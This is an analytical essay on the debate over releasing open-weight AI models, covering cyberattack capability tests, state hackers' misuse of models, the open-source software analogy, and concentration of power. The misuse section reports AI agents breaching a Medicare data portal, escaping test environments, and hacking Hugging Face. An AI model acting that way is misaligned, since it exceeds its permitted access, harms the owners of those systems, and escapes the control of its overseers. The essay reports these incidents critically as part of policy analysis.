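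GLM-5.3 is also capable of carrying out cyberattacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular ran the model through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Even a model that succeeds only once in several tries can be useful to an attacker, who can often keep trying.

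Whether attackers or defenders benefit more depends partly on how fast defenders repair flaws. Mozilla publishes the code for a Firefox fix before the updated browser reaches users, and that code can reveal the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this delay. It built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, each within two days and for about $1,000 of computing. The researchers had spent over $100,000 on preparation and experiments, so a newcomer would probably pay more than $1,000 for a first attack. They spent a similar amount on Google's Chrome browser without success.

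The experiment also helped defenders, because the researchers reported a previously unknown flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it. They recommend that software makers keep each fix private until it is ready to ship, and release fixes faster. Firefox and Chrome already ship updates every week. The researchers make no claim about whether open models favour attack or defence overall.

When attacks take less effort, more targets become worth attacking. The Center for AI Safety's *AI is assisting cyberattacks* notes that AI lets hackers run vast numbers of attacks in parallel, which makes targets such as wastewater plants more attractive. A small utility is unlikely to repair its systems as quickly as a browser company. The US government has started a six-month pilot programme in Texas to find and fix weaknesses at such facilities.

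Early access can give defenders time to prepare, as Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos did. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's two-week delay with OpenAI and Anthropic's lasting requirement that organisations register before using the companies' most capable hacking models. Registration can keep attackers out for longer, but it may exclude small defenders who would benefit from the same tools.

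In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), a supporter of open models, revisited his claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. Soon after he made it, a wave of critical security flaws came to light in what people called "Black October". He largely stood by his view, though nervously, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He also noted that finding a flaw is only one step towards causing harm. Disclosures are an ambiguous sign, since defenders have to find flaws before they can fix them.

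### Recorded misuse

Hackers already use open models. The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI to do routine tasks and write malware, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), a Bloomberg story. The groups like DeepSeek's open-weight models because these perform well and are easy to customise. But TeamT5 could not always tell which model a group had used, and attacks might also have increased for other reasons. The OECD's incident entry, *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026), also names the closed products Claude Code and ChatGPT.

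These groups are experienced and use models far weaker than the best available. If AI did increase their attacks, withholding only the most capable open models would not have prevented the increase.

Another incident entry, OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), describes one person who used DeepSeek to attack real systems with little supervision after Western AI services refused to help. In cases like this, an open model gives an attacker help that closed models don't. But AI wrote the summary, so its claim that the attacks succeeded needs confirmation.

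State-backed hackers misuse closed models too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that Iranian and North Korean groups used AI to research their targets, and that the North Korean group used Gemini, Google's closed model. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described malware that used AI to change its behaviour during real attacks. By May 2026, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was reporting that attackers used AI on an industrial scale. Nobody can monitor open models on private machines as Google monitors Gemini, so comparing the number of known incidents probably makes open models look safer than they are.

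Closed models have also caused harm that no user asked for. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model acting on its own over many steps, breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not learn of it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Other agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and broke into outside systems. Keeping the weights secret did not prevent any of this, but it did leave a company to hold responsible. Artzi notes that Hugging Face made use of this after an OpenAI model hacked it. When an attacker uses downloaded weights, the victim may never identify who ran the model.

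### Measurement and forecast

The laboratory and computer trials measured how much closed models from 2025 helped novices, and the Firefox experiment measured what GLM-5.3 could do to particular software. TeamT5 observed more attacks, but any estimate of how much AI, and open models in particular, contributed to the increase is an inference. Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 deaths a year and his belief that open weights reduce the danger of AI takeover are forecasts. Lambert's expectation that the software industry will cope is also a forecast, as were the warnings that an open model with Mythos's abilities would bring disaster. Repeating the laboratory trial with a 2026 open model would test Greenblatt's assumption that such models significantly help amateurs, but it could not show how many people would use that help to start a pandemic.

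## Does the record of open-source software carry over to frontier AI?

Many supporters of open models argue more from history than from estimates of misuse. Experts once warned that publishing the source code of important software would be dangerous, and they were wrong. Jacks also draws on the software industry in expecting open-source products to displace proprietary ones. If AI models behave like other software, that history is a good reason to expect openness to make them better and safer.

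### The precedent

In the 1980s the computer scientist David Siegel had an office next to Richard Stallman's at MIT. In *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years*, Siegel (2026) recalls thinking that software would advance only if companies kept control of their code, until Stallman persuaded him otherwise after about two years. Stallman wrote GCC, a program that translates programmers' code into instructions a computer can run, and thousands of people later improved it. The main objection to open code at the time was security, because companies assumed that attackers would struggle to break into programs they couldn't read. Siegel replies that publishing code lets developers worldwide find and repair its faults, while hiding it helps only if nobody looks hard. He thinks the advocates of openness won this argument decisively.

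In *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, Daniel Jeffries says he thinks people who want to restrict open AI are repeating a mistake that system administrators made about the open-source operating system Linux. When he began working with Linux in 1998, recruiters told him that all the jobs were in Solaris, a proprietary rival. After he joined the Linux company Red Hat, system administrators told him that only proprietary systems could be secure. Microsoft's leaders called Linux a cancer. Today Linux runs almost every supercomputer and every major cloud service, including most of Microsoft's, and hardly anyone uses Solaris.

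The precedent is strong because the experts were wrong about security, and critics of open models also worry about security. But public code is not always inspected well. Heartbleed, a serious fault in a program that many websites used to encrypt their traffic, had been in public code for two years when researchers reported it in 2014. The developers published a repaired version the same day they announced the problem.

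### From fault to repair

Openness made software safer through a series of steps, and most of them work differently for a model.

| Step | Open-source program | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Find the fault | Outsiders read the code and test the program | Outsiders test the model, but can learn little by reading the weights |
| Repair it | A programmer rewrites the faulty lines | Someone fine-tunes the model, which may hide the fault or cause new ones |
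| Share the repair | The project's maintainers add it to the next version | The repairer publishes a separate model, which the original developer rarely adopts |
| Install it | Users update to protect themselves | Many users update, but anyone who wants the fault keeps the old weights |

Dario Amodei made a similar comparison in a July 2025 podcast interview, transcribed by The Singju Post. He said open source doesn't work the same way in AI because "we can't see inside the model", and that people's contributions don't add up as they do in software. He was talking about competition rather than safety, and called openness a "red herring" because customers care how good a model is and somebody still has to pay to run it. Amodei heads a closed laboratory, so he has an interest in saying this. But Siegel, who wants more open AI, agrees that the weights are opaque, calling them "magic numbers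 you can run but cannot explain".

Siegel considers a model's training code and data the closest thing to its source code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the open-source definition requires. Some research groups do publish everything. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026) lists several models released this way, including Pythia and OLMo, though these are far smaller than the leading open-weight models.

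Even if a developer published its training data, outsiders would struggle to pay for retraining a frontier model. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, compared open AI with Linux in a July 2024 letter that accompanied Llama 3.1, and argued that open systems should be safer because more people can scrutinise them. A programmer can rebuild the core of Linux on a home computer in an afternoon, but training the Llama 3.1 models took 39.3 million hours of processing on Nvidia's H100 chips, or almost 4,500 years on a single chip. An outsider who traced a fault to some of the training data could not afford to retrain the model without that data. Outsiders can adapt the models Meta releases, but they depend on Meta or another rich developer for the next generation. Siegel concedes that companies releasing weights today make no promise to keep doing so.

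The last step in the table matters most for misuse. A security hole in a web server endangers the server's owner, who therefore has a reason to install the repair. A model that will write ransomware endangers other people, and its owner may have chosen it because it will do so. The software record is good evidence that openness helps with faults that hurt the people running a model, such as false answers or a hidden flaw that someone planted during training, but weak evidence about faults that let those people hurt others. It also gives little reassurance about a model escaping human control, since the damage could come before anyone had time to report a fault.

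Jeffries also points to cryptography, where the best methods of encryption are public so that mathematicians everywhere can look for weaknesses. That works because each user keeps a secret key, and knowing the method doesn't reveal the key. A developer who publishes a model's weights keeps nothing comparable secret.

### What outsiders have contributed

People have done more with open weights than Amodei's comparison suggests. Outsiders can examine a model much more closely when its weights are open, even if they can't read it like a program. Researchers who study how a model works need to record the numbers inside it while it answers, change some of them and see what happens. A closed service normally returns only the answer. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now works on its dangers, said in his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* that open-weight models speed up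 safety research and that his own group uses them. The TamperBench experiments, which showed how easily people can remove safeguards, also needed open weights.

People also improve on the models they download. Lambert's list includes Tülu 3, which he helped build in 2024. His team took the basic version of Llama 3.1, trained it further and reported better results than Meta got with its own finished version. They published the data and methods, so other developers could use them.

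Improvements can reach the original developers too, usually as ideas. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, also by Lambert, gives the example of Gated Delta Networks, a more efficient way for a model to keep track of long texts. Academics helped develop the method, which was introduced in late 2024, and by mid-2026 a related design was part of the model Kimi K3, one of the strongest in the world. This resembles the way open source spreads knowledge, but it depends mainly on published papers and smaller open models, so it does not show that developers must release the weights of their most capable models.

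Defenders have a more direct need for capable models. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that when OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used an open model to analyse the attack because its questions set off the security filters of closed ones. The open-source developer antirez complains that unless a company admits them to its security programme, volunteers who maintain public software can't find as many bugs as they otherwise could. If attackers have strong AI and these volunteers don't, open-source software may become less safe than its record suggests.

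### The virus genome

Siegel concedes to the critics that a research paper describes a capability, while published software is the capability itself. But he argues that a scientific result could also help someone do harm, and nobody responds by classifying physics. Governments do classify a little of it, however. American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists. Science has thrived on openness with exceptions for a few very dangerous subjects.

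In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio compared publishing the weights of an AI with human-level abilities to publishing the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus. He wrote that anyone who thinks the sequence obviously shouldn't be published should think twice about publishing the weights. He was writing about future systems, and thought that the open models of the time might be doing more good than harm for safety.

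The answer isn't as obvious as he implied, because the genome of the smallpox virus is already public in an open database run by the US National Institutes of Health. Such sequences help researchers design tests and vaccines, and many scientists think these benefits justify publishing them. Someone could still say that releasing this one was a mistake, but anyone using the analogy would then have to argue for that instead of relying on the reader's instinct.

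The smallpox example also gives Bengio some support. When scientists published the sequence in the 1990s, nobody could build such a large virus from its sequence alone. By 2017 a Canadian team had rebuilt horsepox, a close relative, from DNA ordered by mail. New techniques had made the published sequence more dangerous, and nobody could withdraw it. People could likewise find new uses for a model long after its release, including some that no test before release would have revealed.

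A model differs from a genome in both its dangers and its uses. An attacker can't use a smallpox sequence without a laboratory and considerable skill, and most novices in the 2025 laboratory trial failed even with AI advice. But a model can carry out much of a cyberattack itself. A general-purpose model also has far more harmless uses than the genome of one virus, so society loses more if it is kept secret.

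Some people reply that if everyone had powerful AI, the many with good intentions would defeat the few with bad ones. Bengio answers that this depends on whether defence is easier than attack. An attacker could prepare a biological weapon in secret and release it all at once, and defenders would still have to find a cure.

### Kimi K3 and the letter of July 2026

The software analogy became central to American politics after the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release its weights by 27 July. K3 ranked third on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting subscriptions within three days because it lacked the computing power to meet demand.

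On 22 July a White House adviser said that Moonshot had built K3 through distillation (training a model on another model's answers), using Anthropic's Fable without permission. The Treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions. Lambert doubted that distillation had contributed much and credited Moonshot's own engineering. Stout (2026) observed in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that the government's complaint was about fraudulent access to Fable and smuggled chips, which have little to do with whether Moonshot published the weights.

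Two days later, technology companies published the letter defending open weights, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 25 signatories at first, according to Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026). Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not. Axios reported that K3 had prompted the letter, though Shepard (2026) pointed out that the signatories mentioned neither China nor Moonshot.

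The letter begins with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s and the software that now supports most of the internet. The signatories argue that open weights let businesses and universities use advanced AI without training their own, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They admit that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still think openness may be one of the most important routes to safety, because many people can test a model and develop safeguards for it, just as many programmers can inspect public code.

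In his reply, which Anthropic published, Amodei agreed with the letter about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition. He rejected what he took to be its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories had written that open models broaden defensive capability and let many people develop safeguards, but they did not compare this with the help attackers would get. Amodei gave the example of biology, where an attacker might make a virus quickly but producing and distributing a vaccine could take years. Software makers can sometimes release a fix within days, so the success of open-source software is weak evidence of how openness would work in a field where the fix is a vaccine.

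### Would open models starve the frontier of money?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, also responded to K3 with an economic objection to open-weight models. He called them "inherently decelerationist" and was surprised that people who want faster AI progress liked them. Developers spend a great deal on training a frontier model and hope to recover the money by selling access. If customers can soon download something almost as good, closed laboratories earn less and investors put less into the next model. Ball thought a world of open weights might end with the state providing AI, which he called "full AI communism".

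Stout replied that Linux does many of the same things as Windows and macOS for free, but it didn't stop investment in computing. Companies built Android and much of the cloud business on it, and made their money from services and applications. He also argued that Ball's position is inconsistent, because customers will keep paying for frontier models if they remain much better, and if customers leave, the extra quality wasn't worth the price.

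This is a better reply to the fear of communism than to the fear of delay. Ball's argument requires only that investment fall, not that it disappear. Linux also grew through many small contributions, whereas somebody has to pay for a frontier training run before knowing how good the model will be. Chip makers and cloud companies have a reason to pay, because free models increase demand for what they sell. Siegel wants governments and charities to contribute as well. It is uncertain whether this money would match what closed laboratories can raise.

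So far K3 has not visibly hurt its rivals. In mid-August, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, up from $47 billion in May. But a month is too short to test Ball's prediction, and much of that growth may have come before K3 appeared.

Lambert accepts Ball's economic argument and welcomes the result. He thinks open models will reduce laboratories' profits and so slow the development of the most transformative systems, while spreading existing abilities more widely through the economy. This would give society more time to solve the problems new abilities bring. The slowdown is therefore a reason for anyone who fears AI takeover and wants slower progress to favour open weights. It is more awkward for someone who, like Jacks, supports open models but warns against holding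 progress back.

### Who would control closed AI?

Even if the security analogy fails, open models could be worth having because they limit the power of a few companies and governments. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, calls this the clearest argument for them, according to *Media Monitor*. David Sacks said that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while his own side considers it "too powerful to centralize".

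Siegel compares closed AI to a library whose owners decide which books people may read and quietly rewrite some of them. If a closed model answers a question differently next year, its users can't tell whether the facts or the company changed. Jeffries adds that an organisation that deserves trust today may not deserve it later, because its staff will change. Governments can abuse this control too. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* argues that restrictions the US government and Anthropic imposed within two weeks of each other showed how much power both have over access to AI, and drove businesses and other countries to look for alternatives.

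Leading critics of open weights accept much of this. Bengio expects that very few organisations will be able to afford to train the most advanced systems, and that those organisations will gain immense power. He agrees that open weights help to share that power. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that Amodei concedes that AI tends to concentrate power, because models improve as developers spend more on computing. He thinks open weights help a little but mostly shift power towards whoever has the most chips.

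Kimi K3 shows that he is partly right. It has 2.8 trillion weights, so even a copy compressed to half a byte per weight would take up 1.4 terabytes, far more memory than any home computer has. Most people will have to use it through a company with suitable machines. But many companies can offer the same open model, and customers can switch between them without changing models, which limits any one company's power over its users. Moonshot has kept some control through the licence. Lambert says it requires companies that sell access to K3 to make a separate agreement with Moonshot once they pass $20 million in revenue. Open weights also do not give these companies the means to train a successor.

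The critics would rather control the companies than distribute the models. Bengio suggests governments could force the organisations that build the most powerful systems to share decisions with outside groups, and give trusted researchers supervised access to the code. Amodei says laws and courts can restrain companies like his, and that the rules Anthropic supports often exempt smaller competitors. These proposals keep the weights secret, but they depend on governments using their power well. Open weights protect users even when governments don't, so they appeal to people who distrust both officials and large companies.

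That protection has a drawback for safety policy. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes in *Import AI 465* (2026) that most such policy assumes a small number of companies whose services governments can regulate and whose customers they can check. He writes that releasing a model like K3 completely changes the situation. Supporters agree about the effect but see it as an advantage. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that they value open weights because no single company can control who uses them.

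Lambert, though a supporter, would not want a model far ahead of all others to have open weights. He thinks it is much safer for the best models to stay closed for several months before similar open ones appear. *Media Monitor* reports that many experts favour a similar approach, in which a developer keeps a model closed at first and widens access as evidence of its safety grows. This would give the leading companies a temporary advantage each time, and how much power they gained would depend on what they could do with a few months' lead.
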